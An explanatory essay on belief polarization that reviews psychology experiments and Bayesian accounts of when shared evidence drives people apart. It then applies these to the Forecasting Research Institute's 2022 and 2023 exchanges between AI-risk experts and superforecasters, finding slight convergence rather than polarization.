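# Belief polarization and the lasting gap between AI-risk experts and superforecasters

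## What belief polarization is, and what the experiments show

Belief polarization, which psychologists also call attitude polarization, occurs when two opposed people or groups see the same evidence and each moves further towards its own side. It is an obvious possible explanation for the lasting disagreement between experts on AI risk and superforecasters. In the summer of 2022, and again in April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had experts and superforecasters argue at length about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and both times the two groups ended far apart.

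FRI is a research group that runs forecasting tournaments and studies; the psychologist Philip Tetlock is among the authors of its report on the 2023 exchange. A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about two years. (In 2023 the worried side put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, and the other side put it far lower.)

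Belief polarization occurs when two groups see the same evidence and their beliefs move further apart. Suppose one group puts the chance of a disaster at 40% and another at 5%, and both then read the same file. If their estimates change to 50% and 2%, they have polarized. If their estimates change to 38% and 4%, or to 45% and 10%, the gap is about as wide as before, which is called persistent disagreement. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the groups' starting estimates as well as their final ones.

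Biased assimilation means rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes. The term covers only how people rate evidence, not what they believe after reading it. Much of the argument over polarization is about whether those ratings determine people's later beliefs.

"Polarization" here means that people who started on opposite sides move further apart. Psychologists also use the word for groups that lean one way and become more extreme in that direction after discussion, and *Knowledge through social networks* distinguishes the two. The classic demonstration of the first kind is an experiment about the death penalty.

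### The 1979 experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, studied how people with strong views respond to mixed evidence. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates in class, asking whether they favored capital punishment, whether they thought it deterred crime, and whether they thought the research supported their view. They then selected 48 students with strong, consistent answers, 24 in favor and 24 against.

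Each student read about two fictitious studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The studies also used different methods. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared rates in neighboring states with and without it. The experimenters varied which finding and which method came first.

The student first read a card that gave only the result of a study, and rated on a scale from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their views of the death penalty and its deterrent effect. The student then read how the researchers had done the study, what critics objected to, and how the researchers replied. After rating how well the study was done and how convincing it was, the student wrote a short essay explaining those ratings and rated again how far their views had changed. The student then repeated these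 steps with a study that had the opposite result.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) reran this procedure online with lightly updated materials. Their online appendix gives both sets of averages. Positive changes in the table are towards support for the death penalty.

| | Proponents, 1979 (24) | Opponents, 1979 (24) | Proponents, rerun (50) | Opponents, rerun (68) |
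|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.00 | −1.54 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.68 |
| Reported change after bare result, deterrence | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.86 | −0.44 |
| Reported change after bare result, no deterrence | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.22 | −2.65 |
| Reported change after full details, both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 | 2.58 | −3.06 |

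Both sides clearly showed biased assimilation in 1979. Proponents found the study on their side 3.2 points more convincing than the other, and opponents found theirs 2.2 points more convincing. By the end, proponents reported moving 1.5 points towards the death penalty, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points away from it. Proponents also reported a 1.4-point increase in their belief that it deters crime, while opponents reported a 1.8-point decrease. Guess and Coppock open their paper with the 1979 team's conclusion that research on emotional social issues will "frequently fuel rather than calm the fires of debate".

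The middle rows of the table fit that conclusion less well. In 1979, when the students had seen only a study's result, both groups moved towards it. The finding of deterrence moved proponents up by 1.3 and opponents up by 0.4, and the contrary finding moved proponents down by 0.7 and opponents down by 0.9. The students did not report that each study, including the one that contradicted their view, had pushed them towards their own side until they had the details and criticisms. The rerun gives little support to the idea, which the 1979 figures might suggest, that bare results persuade people and disputes about method polarize them. In the rerun, opponents moved slightly against the bare finding of deterrence (−0.44), and proponents did not move towards the contrary one (0.22).

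### People reporting their own change

The 1979 result is based on students' own estimates of how much their attitudes had changed, not on a comparison of attitudes measured before and after. Those estimates can be wrong. A student who has just written an essay on why the other side's study is shoddy may well feel surer and report a shift, while giving the same answer as in the first survey.

In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) compared self-reported attitude change with attitudes measured before and after, over four studies. They found substantial biased assimilation. On capital punishment, people reported that they had polarized, and those with extreme attitudes generally reported more polarization than moderates, but the before-and-after measurements showed none. On affirmative action, people did not report polarizing. The researchers also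 tested whether people who said they had polarized would go on to write especially strong essays, and found that they did not.

In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao argued that earlier work had failed to distinguish two kinds of change. They counted a move from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization. They called a move from neutral to moderate "articulating a position", which is much less alarming because the person had no firm view before. Genuine polarization occurred, but infrequently. They also presented data suggesting that people's views changed in these experiments mainly because they thought hard about the topic, and that the new evidence added little.

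In their appendix, Guess and Coppock make the stronger claim that no replication of the 1979 study has found polarization when it measured attitudes directly. This is consistent with Kuhn and Lao's finding if a few individuals polarize while the group averages do not. The claim also covers only replications of one design. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) had people read arguments for and against affirmative action and gun control, and report that attitudes strengthened, especially among people whose views were strongest to begin with. Coppock (2021) responds directly to this literature in a book draft, *Persuasion in Parallel*, and argues that the evidence for people hardening against contrary information comes from weak research designs. The 1979 experiment shared the most important weakness of those designs.

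### The missing control group

Even if every student in 1979 had reported their change of mind accurately, the experiment could not have established polarization, which is the causal claim that the evidence drove the groups apart. Testing that claim requires comparing people with the same starting views who saw different evidence, or none. Lord and colleagues had all 48 students read one study from each side, so their design cannot separate the effect of the studies from the effect of thinking and writing about the death penalty. This is a serious problem if Kuhn and Lao are right about what moves people.

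Guess and Coppock ran the missing comparison. They screened 1,659 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labor market, for clear and consistent views on capital punishment. The 683 who took part, 287 proponents and 396 opponents, each read one of six pairs of reports, assigned at random. Each report found that the death penalty reduces crime, that it increases crime, or that the data show no clear pattern.

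One of those pairings, a report from each side, repeated the 1979 experiment, and the right half of the table above shows the results for the 118 people assigned to it. Analyzed the original way, their answers replicated the 1979 finding. The bias in their ratings was, on average, within about half a point of the Stanford students', and their self-reported polarization was two to three times as large, possibly because they answered with on-screen sliders. But even for these 118 people, the result changed when Guess and Coppock used measured attitudes instead of self-reports.

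But when they compared people across the random pairings, those who read two reports in favor of the death penalty ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two reports against it. This was true of both proponents and opponents. Neither group moved away from the evidence on either measure, but the difference in support for the death penalty itself was smaller, at 0.68 points among proponents and 0.22 among opponents. The opponents' figure rests on effects too small to distinguish from chance.

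Guess and Coppock's findings do not quite rule out polarization. They were looking for backlash, meaning a change of mind in the direction opposite to the information, and mixed evidence could drive people apart without any backlash. If a proponent of the death penalty gives three units of weight to a study supporting it and one to a study opposing it, the proponent moves a net two units towards it. An opponent who reverses those weights moves two units away from it. The gap between them grows even though both respond to each study in the direction its evidence supports.

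Their estimates also count against that possibility. Each unwelcome report lowered proponents' belief in deterrence by 0.36 points, while each welcome one raised it by only 0.12. Opponents moved 0.31 points for an unwelcome report and 0.20 for a welcome one. If anything, people gave more weight to the evidence they disliked, although the scale may explain some of this, since a person already near one end has more room to move towards the middle. In both groups, people who read one report from each side believed in deterrence more than people who read two inconclusive ones, whereas polarization would have required opponents to believe in it less. The difference was 0.28 points among proponents and 0.30 among opponents, and only the opponents' difference was clearly more than chance.

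Like the 1979 study, the design lacks a group that read nothing, so the people who read two inconclusive reports have to stand in for one. It also yields averages, and as Guess and Coppock acknowledge, an average can move with the evidence even when some individuals move against it.

They ran two other experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage. Across all three, 23 of their 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, but only 11 were statistically significant. On gun control, attitudes barely moved in a national sample surveyed soon after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The paper's best hint of polarization comes from the minimum-wage experiment, where people who watched one pair of opposing videos ended with a wider spread of opinion than people who watched placebo videos about state wage laws. Backlash would widen the spread, but so would a video that moved everyone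 in the same direction and some people further than others, so the spread alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

*When the Shot Backfires*, a paper on how science communication can fail, points out that lay readers encounter a single consistent set of findings more often than two conflicting studies, which invite them to pick the one they like. The evidence on one-sided information is fairly reassuring. Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested factual corrections on 52 polarized issues, where backfire should appear, with more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that caused it. A more recent experiment with a proper control group, *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, randomly assigned 1,000 climate skeptics to read one of 60 articles on climate change or one of two control articles. In the 935 usable responses, the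 climate articles had small positive effects. They raised belief in the urgency of the problem by 0.23 standard deviations, and an overall index that also counted policy support, personal action and donations by 0.07.

### What people do with arguments they dislike

Biased assimilation held up through all of this, and there is a good account of how it works. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) propose that reading an argument automatically brings related material to mind, including the reader's own opinion. If the argument agrees with that opinion, the reader judges it more or less immediately. If it conflicts, the reader deliberately searches memory for something that would undermine it, and whatever they find also influences their judgment. The model does not require any wish to protect one's beliefs, though Edwards and Smith leave open whether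 such a wish triggers the search.

If people look for flaws only in arguments against their own view, they should take longer to read those arguments and have more thoughts about them, mostly rebuttals. Two rival accounts predict that people will have about as many thoughts about arguments for their view as about arguments against it. One is that people on each side simply have different facts in memory. The other, which the psychologist Ziva Kunda had suggested, is that people look for support for their own conclusion whatever they are reading.

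In the first of two experiments, Edwards and Smith collected the opinions of 54 Michigan undergraduates and, some weeks later, had them rate 14 one-premise arguments on seven issues. One argument was that the state should abolish the death penalty because it risks executing innocent people. A computer timed the students' reading, and afterwards they listed every thought they had about each conclusion. Across both experiments, people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and judged them weaker. Emotional conviction changed both the size and the form of the bias.

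Edwards and Smith describe the polarization of 1979 as a logical consequence of this bias in ratings. That step is the weak one. It holds if a rating of how convincing a study is measures the weight the study carries in the reader's beliefs, as in the sum with three units and one. The two can come apart. Coppock (2019), in an earlier draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, imagines an uncle who spoils Thanksgiving by arguing for a border wall. His progressive relative thinks the arguments are terrible and likes him a good deal less by dessert, yet has also picked up a worry or two about border security and now favors spending slightly more on it. Asked to grade the uncle's case, the relative would give it a very low mark. (Coppock lets the relative's support for the wall itself slip by a point, which he puts down to the company the idea now keeps.)

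Whether biased ratings lead to polarization may then depend on how strong the bias is. *Measuring processing biases in balanced argument experiments* models two opposing effects of hearing both sides: the arguments themselves make people's views more moderate, while biased filtering of those arguments makes them more extreme. As the bias gets stronger, the model switches sharply from moderation to polarization. People could be measurably biased and still become more moderate, which would explain why experiments keep finding the bias but only sometimes find polarization.

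Ordinary persuasion can also move both sides without narrowing the gap between them. Coppock and two colleagues gave people a newspaper column by Senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax. Among about 1,000 Americans recruited online, Democrats and Republicans who had not read the column differed by more than a point on a seven-point scale. Among policy professionals, the difference was about two and a half points. In both samples, the column moved both parties towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point.

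Biased assimilation is well supported, and it appeared at nearly the same strength among Stanford students in the 1970s and online workers in 2014. The evidence for polarization is much weaker. Polarization appears reliably when people estimate how much their own beliefs changed, occasionally among those with the strongest views, and hardly ever when researchers assign the evidence at random and measure beliefs directly. But nearly all of these people were reading or watching alone. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that people might react differently when arguing with an opponent, but they did not test this.

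## When the same evidence should drive people apart

Polarization looks irrational, but judging whether it is requires a standard for how evidence ought to change beliefs. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, which is simplest when written in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. On seeing new evidence, a person should calculate:

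new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises confidence in the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

Suppose Ann gives a claim a 50% probability and Ben gives it 10%. Both then see evidence that they agree is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so both triple their odds. Ann's odds rise from 1 to 3, a probability of 75%, and Ben's rise from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 25%. The gap between their probabilities grows from 40 percentage points to 50, although they responded to the evidence in the same way and Ann's odds are still nine times Ben's.

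Taking logarithms makes this easier to see, because it turns the multiplication into addition:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio shift by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), so the distance between them on that scale stays the same. Persistent disagreement is therefore not a sign that anyone has reasoned badly.

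Measured in percentages, strong evidence eventually brings people together. Five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the first would take Ann to 99.6% and Ben to 96.4%. If two people are still far apart after a long exchange, either the evidence was weak or mixed, or they disagree about what it means. In the second case, more evidence may not help. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* points out that even an endless stream of shared evidence does not guarantee that ideally rational people will agree or avoid polarizing.

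Ann and Ben can move in opposite directions only if they disagree about the likelihood ratio, since a ratio above 1 raises both their estimates and a ratio below 1 lowers both. Imagine two forecasters who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. One thinks very fast economic growth is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, perhaps because it would mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. The other thinks it is half as likely, perhaps because it would mean that people had kept AI under control. If the growth happens and both forecasters follow Bayes' rule, the first one's odds double from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%, and the second one's halve to 0.125, a probability of 11%.

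### What the two people have to disagree about

The forecasters in that example hold opposite views about what growth means. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, asked whether people who agree on much more can still polarize. The reasoners they model agree on which factors influence which, and how strongly. They differ only in their starting beliefs about the factors that no other factor in the model influences.

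Jern and colleagues draw these situations as Bayesian networks, diagrams with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences. The simplest has one arrow, from a hypothesis to the data. For example, two doctors might disagree about which of two diseases a patient has, but agree on how often each disease produces a high cholesterol reading. They then agree on the likelihood ratio, so a high reading must shift them both toward the same disease.

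Now suppose blood sugar also affects the cholesterol reading. High cholesterol is most likely in patients who have the first disease and low blood sugar, or the second disease and high blood sugar. A doctor who thinks the patient's blood sugar is low will take a high cholesterol reading as a sign of the first disease, and a doctor who thinks it is high will take the same reading as a sign of the second. If each doctor already leaned toward that diagnosis, they polarize.

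Jern and colleagues prove that the same data cannot move two people in opposite directions in any network where every path from the starting beliefs to the data runs through the hypothesis. In such a network, once you suppose the hypothesis true or suppose it false, your other starting beliefs don't affect how likely the data are, so both people get the same likelihood ratio. This covers five of the eight small networks they examined. In the other three, a further factor influences the data directly, and sometimes influences the hypothesis too. When Jern and colleagues filled in these three networks with random probabilities, the two people's beliefs moved apart in between 5% and 12% of the trials.

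Trust in a source is one such factor. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows that different levels of trust are enough to polarize two people over mixed evidence, even if they start with the same view of the hypothesis. In the paper's models, different initial views of the hypothesis do not cause polarization by themselves.

Jern and colleagues also offer an account of the 1979 death penalty experiment. Suppose a supporter is 80% confident that the penalty deters murder, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. An opponent has these probabilities reversed, so each thinks the experts probably disagree with them. Both also believe that 90% of studies reach the correct answer when the experts are right, but that only 50% do when the experts are wrong, because of the experts' bias.

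They then read one study for deterrence and one against. If the experts are right, the chance of getting that pair in that order is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the experts are wrong, it is 25%. The conflict between the studies is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong, which each reader counts in favor of their own side. The supporter's probability rises from 80% to about 88%, and the opponent's falls from 20% to about 12%.

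It is a clever account, but it needs both sides to think of themselves as dissenters, and nobody asked the Stanford students about that. Jern and colleagues have a second account that does without it. Here people have a view about how strong the deterrent effect is, on a four-step scale, and they read one study that finds a very weak effect and one that finds a very strong effect. A supporter who thinks a very weak effect unlikely will treat the first study as a fluke. With the numbers in the paper, the supporter goes from 80% to about 85%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results cannot rule such explanations out. (Since later experiments that measured beliefs directly have mostly found no polarization, there may be little here to explain.)

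The accounts matter more for biased assimilation, which is well established. The 1979 team accepted that people may reasonably rate a study higher when it fits what they have good grounds to believe. They objected to people then using those ratings to strengthen the same belief, which looks circular. But Jern and colleagues' ideal reasoner does this. It judges a surprising result to be probably spurious, and so becomes more confident in the belief that made the result surprising. Discarding the result entirely would be a mistake, because it still has some chance of being right.

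### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Edwards and Smith found that people also look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Thomas Kelly (2008) asks whether the resulting beliefs can be reasonable.

Kelly first separates this habit from dogmatism. A dogmatist who believes the death penalty deters murder concludes that any contrary evidence must be misleading and can safely be ignored. Kelly rejects this reasoning because it makes belief depend on the order in which evidence arrives. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, a dogmatist would side with the one they consulted first, perhaps because its office was closer to home.

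The people in the experiments paid more attention to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor without it. A believer in deterrence already has an explanation and stops there. A doubter keeps looking and may find a good alternative, such as the state being richer. Kelly's central claim is that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives you are aware of. In Bayesian terms, the doubter now thinks the low murder rate was fairly likely even without deterrence, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. The believer likewise finds alternative explanations for the studies that count against deterrence. After reading a mixed set of studies, both can be more confident than before and give good reasons for it.

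Order seems to matter here too, since someone who had read the studies in the reverse order might have looked for different flaws. Kelly answers that this person would have ended up with different evidence, if "evidence" includes the explanations a person has thought of as well as the data.

But Kelly concedes that people who know about this habit should be less confident in their long-held views, because they know that their stock of explanations is lopsided, and in which direction. Kelly compares them to someone who hears about a man called Leopold only from an acquaintance who passes on the bad news and leaves out the good. A low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until you learn about the filtering. In the case of the studies, people do the filtering themselves, and Kelly has less firm intuitions about whether ignorance excuses them. Ignorance seems a weak excuse, since a reader who has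 two studies and checks only one could easily have checked the other.

### Polarization that people can see coming

People who know which way their beliefs tend to lean can sometimes predict how those beliefs will change. *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023) points out that ordinary Bayesian reasoning forbids this, because it requires a person's confidence today to equal the average of the confidence levels they might rationally have later, weighted by how likely each is. Dorst calls this requirement Reflection.

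Suppose the forecaster who fears fast growth starts with a 20% estimate of catastrophe, and gives fast growth a 40% chance if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if not. The overall chance of fast growth is then 24%, and seeing it would raise the forecaster's estimate to 33%. In the other 76% of cases, the estimate would fall to about 16%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average exactly the original 20%. Both forecasters can foresee that fast growth would drive their estimates apart, but neither can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average.

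Dorst argues that real polarization is often more predictable than this. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school, and had no opinion on whether truths of meaning differ in kind from truths of fact. Most Oxford students accepted this distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so Cohen could have predicted his future opinion from his choice of university, even though that choice was no evidence for either view.

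Dorst's explanation is that evidence can be ambiguous, meaning a rational person may be unsure how to respond to it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you get a word puzzle that has a solution (heads) or one that doesn't (tails). If you see P_A_ET and think of "planet", you can be certain the coin landed heads. If you can't think of a word, the puzzle may have no solution, or you may have missed it.

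In Dorst's numerical version, half the puzzles have no word, a quarter have a word that you find, and a quarter have a word that you miss. If you find a word, your rational confidence in heads is 100%. If there is no word, it is one third. If you miss a word, it is two thirds because the letters look faintly word-like, but you can't be sure whether you missed a word or there was none. The average is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓, or about 58%, so you can expect to end up above the 50% you started with, even though you also expect the search to make you more accurate. Over many puzzles, you would drift towards believing that most of them have solutions. Dorst thinks that scrutinizing arguments works similarly, because your existing beliefs make it easier to recognize flaws in arguments against your view than in arguments for it.

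*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the ambiguity disappears once you specify what you observe. Either the letters strike you as word-like or they don't, and you can estimate in advance how often they will when there is a word. If you notice nothing, you should drop to one third whenever the search fails, and the average returns to ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, or 50%. A commenter adds a betting argument. If you are at 50% on heads now and expect to be at 52% after the search, you should be willing to sell a $1 ticket on heads for 50 cents and to promise a $1 ticket on tails for 48 cents. You would collect 98 cents and owe $1 however the coin landed, a certain loss of two cents.

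Dorst maintains that the updates he defends can't be exploited in this way. Someone replying to the commenter finds the betting argument effective, but grants that Dorst might refuse to promise the second ticket in advance. The disagreement is over whether a rational person must have a prior opinion about everything they might observe. According to the post, no human could manage this and real beliefs will drift predictably, but the drift is still a failure of rationality. The post's position is stronger for an ideal reasoner, while Dorst's is a more useful description of people doing their best.

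### Errors that background beliefs cannot excuse

Some ways of updating beliefs are errors on any of these accounts. Jern and colleagues imagine a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favors red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. No starting beliefs make that consistent with Bayes' rule.

Adopting whichever theory best fits the evidence is an easier mistake to make than it sounds. Suppose a detective thinks a suspect is 50% likely to be guilty and has two theories about guilty people that seem equally plausible. Under the first, 90% of them look nervous when questioned. Under the second, only 10% do, because they have rehearsed. Under both, half of innocent people look nervous. If the suspect looks nervous, the first theory fits better, and a detective who adopts it outright becomes 64% confident that the suspect is guilty. If the suspect looks calm, the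 second theory fits better, and adopting it also leads to 64%. A detective who weighted both theories by how well they fit would stay at 50% either way.

*Weighting Competing Models* (Aina and Schneider, 2026) found much the same behavior in the laboratory, among people with no stake in the answer and no prior opinion to defend. Participants saw a signal, such as a ball drawn from an urn, and two models of how it might have arisen. The experimenters had picked one of the models at random as the true one. Participants also saw what each model implied, so they only had to combine the two predictions. In a third of answers they gave full weight to the model that fit the signal best, and in another 12% to the one that fit worst. Only 8% of answers matched Bayes' rule. Some participants faced the same pair of models twice with different signals, and in half of these cases their beliefs moved in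 the same direction both times.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has argued that behavior like this shows the mind is not Bayesian, and that people update their beliefs to protect their image of themselves as smart and competent. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that people revise beliefs all the time, including political ones, and that partisans give more moderate answers to factual questions when they are paid a little for correct answers. Exact Bayesian calculation is also far too demanding for any brain. Haydar proposes that the mind approximates it by drawing samples of relevant evidence, favoring evidence it has found useful before. Old evidence for a belief then crowds out new evidence against it, even if the mind handles each sample correctly.

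This explanation is plausible but very flexible, since, as Haydar acknowledges, researchers understand little about how the mind selects its samples. It also doesn't easily fit Aina and Schneider's results, because their participants did not have to retrieve any evidence from memory. A limit on how many possibilities people can consider at once might explain those results better.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025) tested such a limit in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*. They repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which people diagnose a patient who has one of four invented diseases, which are grouped into two classes of two. Participants learn how common each disease is and then see two contradictory test results. In one condition, the results should make an ideal reasoner more confident in the class that already seemed more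 likely, so someone who starts at 65% should end at 83%.

In that condition, 45% of people became more confident, compared with 31% in a control condition where the ideal response was no change. But the average shift in confidence was about the same in both conditions, so people polarized less than they should have. The model that best fit their answers was limited to two hypotheses at a time. In a second study with 1,206 people, Gelpí and colleagues gave some participants a reason to prefer one answer by telling them the other would raise their taxes. This made no clear difference to how they responded to the test results, and models with motivated reasoning fit worse than models without it.

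Researchers therefore can't tell whether people are biased just from whether their beliefs diverge. They also need to know what people would have believed if the evidence had come out the other way. Aina and Schneider could check this by showing people both signals. Outside the laboratory, where events happen only once, researchers have to ask people beforehand how each possible outcome would change their minds.

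## What happened when experts and superforecasters argued about AI risk

FRI put questions of that kind to forecasters in 2023, after a larger exchange in 2022 had left experts and superforecasters far apart. Although neither exchange was an experiment on polarization, FRI collected forecasts at the beginning and end of both. We can therefore measure how far people moved instead of relying, as the 1979 study did, on their own impressions.

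### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other sources. About half were superforecasters and half experts, but only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others included think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general and graduate students with a background in synthetic biology.

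The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then joined teams on an online platform, where they read and challenged one another's reasoning and revised their forecasts. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' main arguments.

Good forecasts about 2100 are hard to reward because nobody will know the answers for decades. For questions beyond 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored well if those predictions were close. To encourage persuasion, FRI had teammates vote on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and paid the winners cash prizes. Neither reward required participants to change their minds, so someone who understood the other side but disagreed with it could still do well.

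The final medians below come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI. "Catastrophe" here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
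| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

To tell whether the argument brought the groups closer or drove them apart, we also need the forecasts from the private first stage. Karger, a research director at FRI, gives them for extinction by 2100 in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The AI experts started at 6% and ended at 3%, while the superforecasters started at 0.5% and ended at 0.38%.

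Both medians fell, so the groups did not polarize. The superforecasters moved away from the experts' starting position, but the experts moved further in the same direction, and the gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. In natural log-odds, it fell from about 2.5 to 2.1. By Karger's own figures, the ratio between the groups fell from twelve to one to about eight to one, which is modest convergence, though he describes persuasion as "largely a wash" and says the ratio stayed at roughly ten to one. The change was statistically significant, but Karger distrusts that result because the calculation treats the forecasts as independent and much else was happening at the time.

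Karger read the debates as they took place, and some of them made no progress. An expert would base a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own estimates of existential risk, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In other threads, a participant changed their forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. FRI did little to steer the debates. It did not require participants to talk by video or assign anyone to notice when two people were stuck and find out why.

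### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The second exchange did have moderators. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023, with 11 people in a "concerned" group and 11 in a "skeptic" group.

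The eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, all came from the tournament. They had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed FRI's researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. For the concerned group, FRI wanted good communicators whom it expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Several members of the concerned group also had strong public forecasting records, so the two groups differed more clearly in opinion than in profession. The label "skeptic" is also slightly misleading, since one member of that group wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

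The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted as unrecoverable if the population stayed below one million, or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative.

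The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. FRI also asked them to read *The Most Important Century*, an essay series by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material on AI risk. Most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI-risk experts. The skeptics therefore saw more of the argument for concern, so the project was not a pure case of two groups seeing the same evidence. If exposure to an opposing argument makes people reject it more strongly, the skeptics had plenty of opportunity to do so.

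| Chance of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptic group, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptic group, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptic group, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The ratio between the medians is far larger here than in the tournament because FRI picked people from the two ends of the debate and asked a different question. The larger ratio is therefore not evidence that the sides drifted apart between 2022 and 2023.

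### Whether the two sides polarized

The concerned group's median fell and the skeptics' rose, the opposite of what would have happened if the argument had polarized them. The two groups converged slightly but still disagreed at the end. The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and from about 5.8 to 5.3 in log-odds. The concerned group's odds of catastrophe were 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end.

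The individual forecasts are mostly consistent with this. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. A sixth skeptic's estimate rose only because of a typing error in the first forecast. Excluding that case, 11 of the 15 people who changed their forecasts moved towards the other side.

Those four are the only sign of polarization in the project, and a weak one. Whenever 22 people rethink a difficult number, a few will move away from the other group's view. Polarization also requires both groups to move apart, and nobody in the concerned group became more concerned.

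The evidence that the skeptics as a group became more worried is just as weak. Their median rose by 0.02 percentage points, while their mean fell by 0.08. Measured with means, the gap in log-odds hardly changed, from about 4.3 to 4.2.

People may also be unable to express such small probabilities reliably. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100. When FRI showed them the known probabilities of some rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Several people in a follow-up picked the lowest probability on the list. FRI had not tried this on superforecasters, whose answers may be more consistent. But log-odds magnify differences between tiny probabilities, so the safest conclusion is that the skeptics did not change their views.

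### Outside events and the missing control group

The concerned group's move from 25% to 20% is larger, but the arguments may not have caused it. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had just been released, and regulators and the public were starting to react. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates gave the policy response as their reason. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attention had made it more likely that governments and companies would coordinate to slow down AI research. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which their original model had largely left out. The project may have contributed to that change by giving the person a reason to think about regulation.

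The other three are also hard to attribute. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Another had shifted some probability from extinction or collapse to an AI "takeover" that would not meet the definition of existential catastrophe. The last gave no reason.

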